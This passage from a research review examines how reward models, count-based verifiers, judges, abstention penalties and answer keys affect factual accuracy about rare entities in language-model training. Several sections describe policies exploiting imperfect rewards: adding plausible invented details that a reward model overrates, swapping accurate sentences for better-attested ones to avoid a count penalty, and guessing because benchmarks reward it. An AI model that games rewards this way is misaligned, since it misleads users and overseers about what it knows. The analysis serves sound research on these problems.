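The most relevant experiment trained reward models to predict 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In both versions of the training data, half of the familiar examples were correct answers. When all the unfamiliar examples were correct, the reward model's predictions for unfamiliar inputs rose towards 1, even for wrong answers. When all the unfamiliar examples were wrong, the predictions fell towards 0, even for correct answers. A judge therefore approves plausible errors if the answers it couldn't check during training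 were mostly correct, not simply because it lacks the knowledge.

### A reward model that expects the worst

Data for training reward models can easily include correct facts that the reward model can't recognise, particularly when a stronger model wrote the data. Kang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for short biographies and for plots of books and films, and used FActScore to label the facts in 10,000 responses for each task. They trained a reward model based on Llama 2 7B on these labels. Because GPT-3.5 could give correct facts that Llama 2 7B had no means of recognising, the reward model would learn that unfamiliar facts are often true. When it scored text from the model that would become the policy, it overestimated the reward more for less familiar subjects.

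Their remedy, a conservative reward model, differs only in the source of its training examples. Llama 2 7B itself generated the 10,000 responses, so the reward model lacks the same facts as the model that produced its training data. Responses about unfamiliar subjects are therefore mostly wrong and receive low labels, and the reward model learns to give unfamiliar claims a low score. These shared gaps in knowledge make the training data useful, although they cause the problem when a judge scores a policy.

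The reward for a whole response was +2 for each correct fact and −3 for each incorrect one. A claim that is correct with probability *p* has an expected reward of 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 3, which is positive only if *p* is above 0.6. Suppose a standard reward model gives an invented detail a 0.7 probability of being correct. Including the detail raises the estimated reward by 0.5, so the policy learns to add more like it. If a conservative reward model gives the same detail a probability of 0.3, including it lowers the estimated reward by 1.5, and the policy learns to leave it out.

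Reinforcement learning with the conservative reward model produced more accurate text. In biographies, an average of 47% of facts were true after supervised finetuning, 53% after reinforcement learning with the standard reward model and 64% with the conservative one. For plots, the figures were 45%, 54% and 80%. The two reinforcement-learning policies produced about the same number of true facts, so most of the difference between them came from the conservative policy stating fewer false ones.

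One of the obscure titles was *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet series. The supervised model described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy called Jimmy. The policy trained with the conservative reward described it as a series of short films featuring puppets, which is wrong about the format but much closer.

However, the two reward models differ in more than their default for unfamiliar claims. The conservative model was trained on text from the same base model as the policy, while the standard one was trained on GPT-3.5's text and then scored Llama's. Reward models usually do better on the kind of text they were trained on, so some of the gain may have come from that match. FActScore also supplied both the training labels and the final scores. If it consistently marks true but undocumented facts as false, omitting those facts would raise a policy's score. Kang and colleagues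 concede that their account fits wholly unfamiliar questions best, and that many real questions are partly familiar.

Later work keeps the cautious default but produces it in other ways. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) measures whether models recognise named entities and instructs a general language model to act as an asymmetric judge. This judge may use anything it knows to refute a response, but it may credit a fact only if the answer key or its own reliable knowledge confirms it, so a plausible detail about an entity it does not recognise earns nothing. The instruction replaces thousands of labelled examples, but it works only if the judge can tell knowledge from a plausible guess. There is some reason to doubt that it can, since the models mentioned earlier claimed to recognise up to a fifth of invented names.

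Speed has also become a weaker reason to rely on a reward model's memory. Kang and colleagues considered FActScore too slow to supply rewards directly during reinforcement learning. Fan and colleagues have since trained two Qwen models with a reward that includes it, and 100 training steps took about 13 hours for one model and 19 for the other.

### Replacing the judge with a count

Fan and colleagues' method, CorVer, scores each sentence by how often its subject and object appear together in Wikipedia, rather than trying to improve the judge. A small language model extracts the first usable subject and object from the sentence, for example "Michigan" and "Seton Hall" from a sentence about a basketball final. CorVer discards the relation between them and keeps the main words of both names. It then counts the places in Wikipedia where all of these words appear within a window of 1,000 tokens.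 Michigan and Seton Hall have a count of 389.

The researchers annotated 700 sentences by hand to see whether the count predicts accuracy. The table shows the reward for each range of counts. The researchers report the first and last percentages directly, and the middle two are approximations based on the differences they report between groups.

| Co-occurrences | Reward for the sentence | Share of sentences that were correct |
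|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 23% |
| 1 to 4 | −0.1 | about half |
| 5 to 19 | 0 | about 70% |
| 20 or more | +0.1 | 81% |

One sampled answer about the Philadelphia Flyers named Philipp Mehldau as governor of Pennsylvania when the team last won the Stanley Cup. No such governor existed, and the sentence lost 0.2 because its count was zero. Another sentence, about the team beating the Buffalo Sabres, had a count of 16,484 and earned 0.1. That sentence also gave the wrong date and game number for the deciding match, but CorVer did not penalize these errors because it checks only the first pair in each sentence.

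The count is a small part of the total reward. Every token in an answer also receives +2 if the final answer matches the answer key and −1 if that answer is wrong or the model declines to answer, plus a reward for correct formatting. The count can change a sentence's reward by at most 0.3, compared with 3 for the final answer. CorVer therefore still needs an answer key for the fact in question, and the counts mainly separate good supporting sentences from bad ones.

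Fan and colleagues trained six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and all six improved on all five question sets. Training was also fast. For two Qwen models it took an average of 1 hour 49 minutes, against about 10 hours for the quickest competing method, though the training settings differed. The researchers then divided PopQA into quarters by the subject's page views. The table gives the gains in percentage points:

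| Model | Least popular | Second quarter | Third quarter | Most popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.33 | 4.66 | 6.98 | 11.91 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.79 | 3.59 | 2.75 | 6.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.54 | 3.37 | 6.70 | 7.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.50 | 4.18 | 4.04 | 8.77 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 8.59 | 7.08 | 13.83 | 19.37 |
| Qwen3-14B | 12.37 | 8.57 | 11.44 | 20.16 |
| Mean | +7.02 | +5.24 | +7.62 | +12.34 |

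If counting helped mainly by correcting errors that a model judge would miss, the gains should be largest for rare entities, where judges have the least knowledge. But every model gained most on the most popular quarter of entities. This does not rule out the argument, because a policy may also have more partly learned facts about popular entities that any reward could bring out. The gains on rare entities also seem to depend on the set-up. An earlier version of the paper, which used a penalty of 0.3 for a zero count and a different evaluation, reported a gain of 5.47 points for Llama-3.1-8B on the rarest quarter, compared with 1.54 in the table.

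That earlier version also reports retraining Llama-3.1-8B with parts of the method removed one at a time. The table below includes NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google.

| Training | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 40.7 | 28.9 |
| Full method | 76.5 | 48.3 | 35.3 |
| Without the counts | 71.3 | 45.9 | 34.6 |
| Without the answer-key reward | 76.1 | 42.6 | 31.7 |
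| Counts averaged over the whole answer | 72.9 | 46.3 | 34.9 |
| Without selecting questions by difficulty | 75.0 | 46.0 | 33.5 |

On TriviaQA, the whole improvement disappeared without the counts. On PopQA, the set with the most obscure subjects, removing them reduced the 6.4-point gain by only 0.7 points, so the answer key and the rest of the training produced nearly all of that gain. The counts raised PopQA accuracy by almost 3 points when the answer-key reward was absent, but they added little once the policy had an answer key to learn from.

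Stricter counting methods did worse. When CorVer scored each sentence by the lowest count among all its subject-object pairs, the average answer length of a 3-billion-parameter policy fell from 150 to 40, and its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 62% to 57%. Shorter answers were less likely to include a rare pair. Requiring the relation to appear as well lowered accuracy by about one point, because Wikipedia may say that someone "directed" a film where the policy wrote "was the director of".

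### Whether judge and policy really share their errors

Fan and colleagues hypothesize that judging is circular, meaning that the verifier lacks the same facts as the policy. They give three examples of factual errors that GPT-4o-mini accepted. These show that a model judge can miss such errors, but three chosen examples cannot show how often this happens or whether the judge missed the errors because it lacked the same facts as the policy.

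The comparisons with other training methods do not settle this either. One of these methods, FSPO, uses a small model to decide whether one text supports another, so it depends less on remembered facts than a judge working from memory. With Llama-3.1-8B, FSPO and CorVer scored almost the same on PopQA (36.8% and 36.7%), but CorVer led by 4 to 5 points with the other three models. The methods differ in too many other ways for that lead to show that a judge's missing knowledge was responsible.

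A count also has gaps, and they tend to be in the same places as the judge's. A fact with a low count in Wikipedia often appears in few documents, so both the judge and the policy are likely to lack it. The advantage of a count is that a false claim cannot pass just by sounding plausible. For rare entities, though, using a count mostly replaces mistaken approval with rejection, as the conservative reward model does.

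According to the audit, about a quarter of the sentences with a zero count were correct, but CorVer penalises them as heavily as fabricated ones. Roughly half of those with one to four co-occurrences were correct, and they also lose 0.1. The problem should be worse for subjects outside Wikipedia, which lacks an article on 43% of the subjects that *LLMpedia* covers. If Wikipedia never mentions a person, every sentence that names them will have a count of zero, however accurate it is.

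If all the sampled answers about Singh have a count of zero, each loses 0.2, and the penalty does not change which answer training favours. The penalty matters when it does not apply to some sentences in the group. A policy can avoid it by replacing an accurate sentence about Singh with one about *John Carter*'s director, whose name appears with the film's title many times in Wikipedia. The counting rule also gives priority to capitalised words, so "Tj Singh was an actor" and "Tj Singh was a visual effects artist" may produce the same query and count.

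### What a better judge would change

Badshah and colleagues tested four judges on answers from two models, first from memory and then with the top three web results for the question. The percentages below are the share of correct verdicts on PopQA:

| Judge | Qwen3-8B's answers, from memory | Qwen3-8B's answers, with search | Llama-3.1-70B's answers, from memory | Llama-3.1-70B's answers, with search |
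|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47 | 84 | 60 | 75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44 | 88 | 61 | 77 |
| Qwen3-14B | 65 | 88 | 66 | 77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68 | 88 | 64 | 77 |

Judging from memory, Llama-3.1-8B was 68% accurate on Qwen3-8B's answers, while Qwen3-8B itself was 44% accurate. On Llama-3.1-70B's answers, the two judges differed by only 3 points. We would expect this pattern if models overlook errors they would make themselves. But most of Qwen3-8B's answers were probably wrong, so a judge that rejected more of them would also have scored well, whether or not it knew more, and overall accuracy cannot distinguish these explanations.

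Search helped every judge and almost removed the differences between them. The judges did lack knowledge, but three search results made up for most of what was missing. This favours the evidence view for any verifier that can search, at least where a web page answers the question.

The judge's 88% accuracy may still be too low for a training reward. If about 21% of Qwen3-8B's answers were correct and all the judge's remaining errors were false positives, more than a third of the rewarded answers would be wrong. That is the worst case, and some of the errors were presumably false negatives. PopQA also mixes famous and obscure subjects, so accuracy on the rarest could be much lower than the average. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) argues that search will not close that gap unless the index first makes rare entities easier to find. In the experiments by Badshah and colleagues, search also made the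 judge less certain for 14 to 29% of answers.

A developer can discard verdicts about which the judge is uncertain. Badshah and colleagues used answers with known labels to set an uncertainty cut-off that keeps the error rate among accepted verdicts below a chosen limit with high probability. With a limit of 20%, Qwen3-8B could judge only 3% of its own PopQA answers from memory, but all of them with search available. With a limit of 5%, it could judge almost none even with search. The limit applies to the average error rate across all accepted verdicts, so a judge could satisfy it while erring much more often about rare entities than about popular ones.

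A judge with an answer key needs little knowledge of its own. *Inside-Out* (2025) gave a language model the correct answer along with each response. For one type of fact, the model's verdicts were right 99.76% of the time. It accepted every correct answer, but about 9% of the answers it accepted were wrong. Its overall accuracy was high partly because most responses were easy to reject.

A judge with no answer key or search has to rely on its own knowledge, and a larger model should have more of it. *Inside-Out* makes this point about its own choice of judge, and in the table above Qwen3-14B judged Qwen3-8B's answers much better than Qwen3-8B did. The difference may be greater with today's strongest models. Gemini-3-Pro could complete nearly all the rare facts in the Wikipedia test described earlier, so it should share relatively few gaps with a small policy. Using a larger judge helps the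 developer of a frontier model less, because there is no much better informed model to use.

A judge from another developer might have different gaps in its knowledge. In *Beyond Questions*, DeepSeek V3.2's precision trended upward as entities became more popular, while Llama 4 Scout's showed no such trend and stayed between 0.43 and 0.46. However, these averages do not show whether the two models lack the same individual facts, and a second judge helps only with the policy's errors that it can recognise.

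## The view that the model's own missing knowledge sets the limit

Some researchers think that even a perfect verifier, with every fact about Tj Singh, would help less than it seems, because a reward only makes the policy's existing answers more or less likely. If pretraining left the correct answer, "visual effects", too improbable to appear among the sampled answers, the verifier could only reject each sample, without revealing what the answer should have been.

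A model learns little from being told whether its guess about an unknown fact is right. If it has no idea of someone's birthday, it has 365 dates to choose from. Eight random guesses include the right date about 2% of the time, and each wrong guess rules out only one date. Even a correct guess gives the model information about only one person, since one birthday doesn't help to predict another. Training would have to cover every rare fact separately, and a developer whose answer key contained all those facts could train the model on them directly. On this view, the most useful thing a model can learn from rewards about rare entities is when to abstain.

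### How often a model must see a fact

The case for this limit starts with document counts. Kandpal and colleagues matched the names in 2.1 terabytes of training text to known entities. For each question, they counted the documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. This method overcounts, since only 33% of the 300 matching documents they read contained enough information to answer the question, though another 27% contained some relevant information. Even so, BLOOM-176B, an open model from 2022, correctly answered 25% of questions with about ten matching documents and more than 55% of those with 10,000.

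How often the subject alone appeared also correlated with accuracy overall, but the correlation disappeared for facts whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. A fact about a common subject can therefore still be rare.

Kandpal and colleagues found that people given the relevant Wikipedia text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder. The researchers also trained two models with 4.8 billion parameters, one on a full web corpus and one on the same corpus without the documents relevant to a sample of questions, which made up about 30% of the text. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. On questions with few, the difference was small because the first model already did poorly. The experiment is therefore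 good evidence that relevant documents in the training data cause a model to know common facts, but weaker evidence that they do so for rare ones.

On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of its size. Extending that line suggested that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy, although the paper's introduction mentions 10¹⁵. Collecting more text seemed unlikely to help either, because five separately built corpora covered much the same facts, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between their document counts.

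The forecast now looks much too high, given how many rare facts Gemini-3-Pro knew in the Wikipedia test by Calderon and colleagues. Google does not publish the model's size, but it must be far below 10¹⁸ parameters, which would fill a million terabytes at one byte each. The BLOOM line was fitted to models trained on the same corpus, whereas later developers also trained on much more text. The forecast and the Gemini-3-Pro result also come from different tests, so the comparison is loose. But smaller models still know little about rare entities. In tests described below, Qwen3-14B answered only 19% of PopQA's questions correctly before any instruction training, and most of the reward experiments in this field use models of that size or smaller.

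### What facts seen once reveal

Kalai and Vempala separately argue in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that some errors are unavoidable even for a model that remembers everything it reads. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) to models that answer questions and can abstain. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

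The reasoning rests on a statistical estimate from 1953. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text lacks that birthday. Likewise, the next statement from a similar source has about a 20% chance of giving a birthday that the corpus lacks. A model that reproduces the proportions of its training text will therefore state birthdays it has never seen about 20% of the time, and with 365 dates to choose from, it will get nearly all of them wrong. The argument uses the number of facts seen once to estimate how many facts the corpus is missing, and does not assume that the model forgets what it saw once.

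The 2025 version connects these errors to a yes/no test. Half the statements in the test are true ones drawn from the training distribution and half are random false ones. The model's own probabilities decide which statements count as true. Then:

err ≥ 2 · err(test) − |*V*| / |*E*| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err(test) is its error rate on the test. |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of plausible-looking statements that are true and false, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the proportions in the training text. For birthdays, |*V*|/|*E*| is about 1/364, so if a model misjudges 10% of the test statements, the false share of its output must be at least 19.7% minus δ. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will also fail to catch invented birthdays when it is used as a judge.

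The result assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real text does, and Kalai and colleagues expect that to raise the error rate. The result also assumes that the model is well calibrated, meaning that δ is small, which they argue pretraining tends to produce. The original argument further requires that true statements be scarce among the plausible ones and that no unseen statement be much more likely to be true than another. *Innovation* (2026) restates these conditions and adds that one form of the bound becomes empty once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements, unless we make a further assumption about their probabilities.

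Birthdays fit these conditions well, but many other facts don't. Mallen and colleagues found that models can often guess a person's country from the name, and a film credit narrows someone's profession to a few dozen jobs. The floor should be lower where such patterns exist.

The bound also applies only to a model fresh from pretraining. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, so later training can push errors below the bound by teaching the model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues think this seldom happens because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an abstention. Under that rule, a model that always guesses when unsure outscores an otherwise identical model that abstains. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, each time requesting an answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

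### Teaching the missing facts directly

If the developer has the correct answer, the obvious alternative to rewarding it is to train the model on it. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured what this costs. They began by sorting questions built from Wikidata triples according to what Google's PaLM 2-S already knew. The model answered each question with ten different sets of examples in the prompt. For each set, they recorded its most likely answer and 16 random samples:

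| Category | Correct answers from the model | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most likely answer always correct | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most likely answer sometimes correct | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only some random samples correct | 17% |
| Unknown | None correct | 36% |

The case of Scott McGrew's occupation, a weakly known fact, resembles Singh's. When the model was asked what McGrew does for a living, its most likely answers included "film director" and "actor", but the correct answer, "journalist", appeared among the random samples.

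Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size that contained different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. It learned the unknown facts far more slowly than the known ones. After five to ten passes through the data, when accuracy on held-out questions peaked, it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown facts from the training data made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned everything, and accuracy on other questions had fallen. A simple equation fits the results closely:

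accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known facts learned / all training facts) − 8.3 · (unknown facts learned / all training facts)

When half of a dataset is known to the model and half is unknown, the predicted accuracy is 40.6% if the model learns only the known half and 36.4% if it learns both. The effect was in the same direction but smaller for question types not in the training data.

Training on unknown facts alone gave the worst results. Between the early stopping point and the fiftieth pass, accuracy on highly known test questions fell from 96% to 56%, so the model lost facts it had previously always answered correctly. Its accuracy on unknown test questions reached only 3%, because learning one arbitrary fact does not help the model answer questions about another. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a possible explanation from earlier work: after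 a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

These experiments used supervised fine-tuning. In methods such as GRPO, the model trains on its own answers, so a fact it never produces can't enter training. Such methods therefore can't teach the model that fact, and for the same reason they avoid most of this harm. Fifty passes is also an extreme amount of training. A developer who stops early avoids most of the damage, but the model then has not learned the rare facts either.

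### When a reward favours answering

If the facts are out of reach, the reward should at least discourage guessing. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ. A policy that is right with probability *p* expects *p* − λ(1 − *p*) from answering. This is positive only if

*p* > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, answering pays if the policy is more than 50% likely to be right. With λ = 3, it must be more than 75% likely. With λ = 0, which is how most benchmarks score answers, guessing pays however unlikely the guess is to be right. The expected rewards for answering are:

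| Chance of being right | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| 60% | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| 90% | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.6 |

The policy does not have to calculate *p* for GRPO to apply this threshold. An abstention has a reward of 0, so its advantage is positive whenever the average reward of the group is negative. That happens when the share of correct answers among the attempts is below λ/(1 + λ). The table shows groups of four samples, one of which is an abstention, with λ = 1:

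| The three attempts | Advantage of abstaining | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 wrong | +1.73 | none sampled | −0.58 |
| 1 correct, 2 wrong | +0.30 | +1.51 | −0.90 |
| 2 correct, 1 wrong | −0.30 | +0.90 | −1.51 |
| 3 correct | −1.73 | +0.58 | none sampled |

If wrong answers earned 0 instead, the three wrong attempts in the first row would earn the same reward as the abstention, and the policy would learn nothing from that group. The penalty lets the policy learn from groups that mix wrong answers with abstentions, but not from groups in which every answer is wrong.

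*TruthRL* (2025) trained policies this way using GRPO, with a reward of 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. A binary reward, which treats abstentions and errors alike, soon reduced abstention to nearly zero. With the three-level reward, the policy kept abstaining on a meaningful share of questions. In groups that contained an abstention and at least one correct answer, abstention became less common during training, so the policy did not learn to abstain on everything.

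However, this threshold assumes a perfect verifier. With an imperfect one, the threshold applies to the probability that the verifier accepts the answer. Suppose the verifier rejects 30% of correct answers about rare entities and accepts no wrong ones. With λ = 1, an answer must then be more than 71% likely to be correct for answering to have a higher expected reward than abstaining. With λ = 3, abstaining always has the higher expected reward, because even an answer that is certain to be correct has only a 70% chance of acceptance. A large penalty that works well for famous people could therefore train the policy to abstain on questions about rare entities, even those it can answer correctly.

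### Withholding parts of a long answer

A biography can contain thirty claims of very different reliability, so a choice between answering and refusing is too crude. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) used five long-answer benchmarks to test methods that train models to abstain. They scored each answer with VeriScore, which here combines the share of the answer's claims that search results support with the number of supported claims. Training Qwen3-8B to abstain reduced its average score from 65.6 to 30.2. An answer with no supported claims scores zero by definition, so even a well-judged refusal would lower the average.

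Their own method, calibration-aware generation, applies the threshold to parts of an answer. The model first reasons about the question, and VeriScore checks the claims in each step of its reasoning. A step counts as reliable if the share of its claims that are supported reaches a cut-off. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to remove or soften whatever depends on unreliable steps, without adding anything new. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 5,000 such examples, which taught it to label the reliability of its own steps and leave the doubtful ones out of its answer.

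In an appendix, Luo and colleagues derive the same threshold as above for any gain and loss, and calculate the expected loss from misjudging one's own reliability. If the estimated chance of being right is never off by more than ε, that loss is at most (1 + λ)ε per decision, or 0.4 when λ = 3 and ε = 0.1. Such estimates are likely to be worst for rare entities.

On biographies, the method raised Qwen3-8B's score from 39.9 to 49.7 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 48.2 to 61.1. After a further stage of training, Qwen3-8B's answers were 63% shorter than the original model's. But giving the original Qwen3-8B retrieved evidence raised its biography score to 84.4, a gain of more than 44 points, compared with about 10 from teaching it what to omit. This supports the claim that missing knowledge is the main limit on the model, although it also shows that the limit applies mainly when the model answers from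 memory.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, built a reward called KLCF from the base model's existing knowledge. For each training question, the base model writes eight answers. A verifier checks their claims against Wikipedia, and the important supported claims become a checklist. The researchers also train a small reward model on the supported and refuted claims. Reinforcement learning then rewards the policy for covering the checklist, not contradicting it, and making claims that the reward model rates as true. Smaller terms reward good style and valid formatting and penalise excessive length.

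Because the base model wrote the training claims, the small reward model resembles the conservative one that Kang and colleagues trained. The checklist adds pressure in the opposite direction, towards saying more. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B, where recall rises with the number of supported facts:

| Reward used in training | FActScore | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | LongFact recall |
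|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.8% | 0.435 | 0.661 | 0.614 |
| FActScore | 54.8% | 0.473 | 0.532 | 0.634 |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 0.424 | 0.678 | 0.729 |
| Reward model only | 69.6% | 0.724 | 0.369 | 0.633 |
| Checklist and reward model | 61.2% | 0.552 | 0.681 | 0.776 |

The reward model alone gave the most accurate text but cut recall on LongWiki nearly in half. Adding the checklist restored recall and still left FActScore 14 points above the untrained model's.

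Li and colleagues state that KLCF is meant to make the model express what it has learned, not to teach it new facts. KLCF may help less with rare entities than these averages suggest, because it leaves claims out of both the checklist and the reward model's training data when Wikipedia offers too little evidence about them. The policy therefore gets no recall credit for stating a correct fact that Wikipedia leaves out, and the reward model has to score such claims without having been trained on similar examples.

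### Facts that are stored but not recalled

The main reply to this view is that a wrong answer doesn't prove the fact is missing. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, asked Llama-2-7B-chat for the same facts in different words and collected cases where it was right with one wording and wrong with another. It correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics". When the prompt was a question about Barrow's professional field, it responded that the biographical information did not make this clear.

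The researchers then used each of the model's 32 layers to rank possible next words from that layer's internal state. At the most favourable layer, the correct word ranked first in 78% of cases where the final answer was right and 31% where it was wrong. In most failures, the correct word never became a leading candidate, and in some it did but later layers suppressed it. Failures were only slightly more common for subjects with fewer page views. These results show that a model can store a fact and still fail to give it as an answer. However, the study cannot show how many rare facts are stored, because it selected facts that the model had given correctly at least once.

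Calderon and colleagues' results for Gemini-3-Pro suggest that the model has stored many of the facts it fails to recall, and that reasoning before answering helps it recall them. Reasoning doesn't help every model, though. In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) found that a prompt to reason step by step lowered the PopQA accuracy of Qwen3-4B's base version from 13.1% to 10.9% and raised Llama3-8B's only slightly, from 23.7% to 24.3%. Base models haven't been trained to reason towards an answer, which may explain the difference.

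Liu and colleagues also checked each model's 50 most likely answers. Qwen3-14B's first answer was correct for 19% of PopQA questions, while its top 50 included a correct answer for 42%. They take this as a sign that the model had learned those facts. This overstates what the model knew, because 50 answers will often include the right occupation or country by chance. In one of their examples, the model ranked "Yungay Province" 29th when asked what Yungay is the capital of. That answer repeats the name in the question, so the model could have produced it without knowing anything about the place. Its probability was about 6 × 10⁻³³, so a policy would never sample it in training, and a reward could not reinforce it.

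The categories of Gekhman and colleagues give a better estimate of which questions a reward can help with. PaLM 2-S sometimes correctly answered the maybe-known and weakly known questions, which together made up 40% of the total. A reward can reinforce those correct answers, and the model has room to improve. The unknown questions made up 36%, and none of the model's 170 answers to each was correct. Newer and larger models should have fewer unknown facts, but the share of unknown facts will be higher among the rarest entities.

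Practice on some facts can also improve recall of others. When Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on maybe-known facts alone, it correctly answered 70% of questions about different maybe-known facts, compared with 60% after training on highly known facts. The KLCF results are consistent with this. Recall on LongFact rose from 0.614 to 0.776 with a checklist containing only facts the base model had already stated. Neither result separates rare entities from popular ones, and the second came from reinforcement learning on long answers, where a policy can raise its recall by including more of the facts it has already learned.

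Rewarding abstention may interfere with this kind of improvement. Suppose the policy is right about Singh once in three attempts. In the second row of the GRPO table, the correct answer gains most, but abstaining also gains, and abstention's share of the benefit grows as λ increases. If the policy settles on abstaining, it stops producing the attempts that could have taught it the answer. A developer could reduce this conflict by starting with a small penalty and raising it once accuracy stops improving.

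### Correcting the model during pretraining

Liu and colleagues accept that later training is a poor time to add facts, but conclude that developers should act earlier rather than settle for abstention. They blame the imbalance in the training text. If "Brand A shoes are red" appears 1,000 times as often as "Brand B shoes are blue", a model can predict most of the text well by learning that shoes are red, whatever the brand. A model could learn to answer "actor" for Singh in the same way, and more training on his real profession would then have to overcome that tendency.

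PretrainRL lowers the probability of the popular wrong answer and raises that of the true one. For each type of question, the researchers collect the model's 20 most frequent answers. They pair each correct answer with five wrong ones from this list and train with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model to prefer one answer over another without a separate reward model. They also continue ordinary next-word training on the correct answers. The "pretraining" here is extra training of finished base models.

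| PopQA accuracy | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13.1% | 16.3% |
| Preference training only | 9.7% | 13.1% |
| Next-word training only | 30.0% | 38.5% |
| PretrainRL | 37.7% | 48.6% |

The preference pairs reduced accuracy on their own, but they added 8 to 10 points when combined with next-word training, which fits the argument that popular wrong answers interfere with correct ones. The full method raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 19.4% to 63.4%.

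These gains are not comparable with those from a reward that only judges the policy's own answers, because Liu and colleagues trained on PopQA's questions and answers, repeated three times, and then reported accuracy on PopQA. The scores probably largely reflect how well the models memorised those answers. Memorisation is useful if a developer has a reliable list of rare facts, but these scores do not show that the method improves recall of facts outside the list.

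The evidence for acting early is also weak. PretrainRL raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 24.6 points when applied to the base version and by 22.5 points when applied to the instruction-tuned version. If knowledge became rigid after pretraining, we would expect a larger difference.

The researchers checked whether the extra training damaged other abilities. Qwen3-4B's score on the exam benchmark MMLU barely changed, but its score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 71.8 to 66.1. Supervised fine-tuning did far more damage, reducing accuracy on school mathematics problems from 84% to under 1%. None of these benchmarks, however, measures whether a model that has learned thousands of unfamiliar facts makes more errors than before about the rare entities it was not taught, which is the harm Gekhman and colleagues found.

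## Whether answer keys for rare facts can be trusted

All three views assume that a correct label exists, because otherwise nobody could tell a good reward from a bad one. That assumption needs checking for rare entities, because each answer comes from a record that may be incomplete, out of date or wrong without anyone having noticed.

### Where the answers come from

The easiest source of answer keys is a knowledge graph such as Wikidata. PopQA puts Wikidata's triples into hand-written templates, whereas Kumar and colleagues had GPT-3 write the questions. When they gave it only an army officer's name and the property "conflict", it wrote a question about what conflict he was "involved in", which could mean a quarrel. When they added the answer, World War II, it wrote "served in" instead. They also discarded unsuitable properties by hand, such as "family name", because the question would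 contain the answer. This produced two sets of 27,691 questions each. The method does not check whether the triples are true.

Human writers can check answers more thoroughly. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions. (This is a different team from the one behind SAFE.) One annotator wrote each question and answer and linked to a supporting page. A second annotator answered the question without seeing the first answer. The researchers kept a question only if the two answers matched, the second annotator considered the answer indisputable and unlikely to change, and the sources came from at least two websites.

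More recent projects use language models to do much of the question writing. For *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) used a GPT-5 agent to write 6,000 questions from authoritative publications in fields such as law, health and software. The agent also revised or removed ambiguous questions. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" became a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Many of the questions concern obscure professional facts rather than little-known people or places. Jackson and colleagues give no error rate for the answers.

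In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) describe a suite of tests from Google that includes FACTS Parametric, a set of 2,104 closed-book questions. They started from questions that many users ask and chose the least frequent topics among them. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the answers with a search tool, and three people checked each one. Every answer also needed a supporting Wikipedia page.

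### One question and five false negatives

Consider an invented question: "Who conducts the Zelenivka choir?" The answer key contains one name, Oleksandr Hryhorenko. Each row below describes a different fault that would make the verifier reject a correct answer:

| Fault in the key | Correct answer from the policy | Why it earns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete list | Iryna Bondar | The choir has two conductors, but the key names only one |
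| Missing transliteration | Alexander Grigorenko | This is the Russian-based spelling of the same man's name |
| Shared name | Petro Savchuk | He conducts the choir of another village called Zelenivka |
| Outdated value | Maria Lysenko | She replaced Hryhorenko after someone wrote the key |
| Unchecked source | Taras Koval | The key relies on one news report, which named the wrong man |

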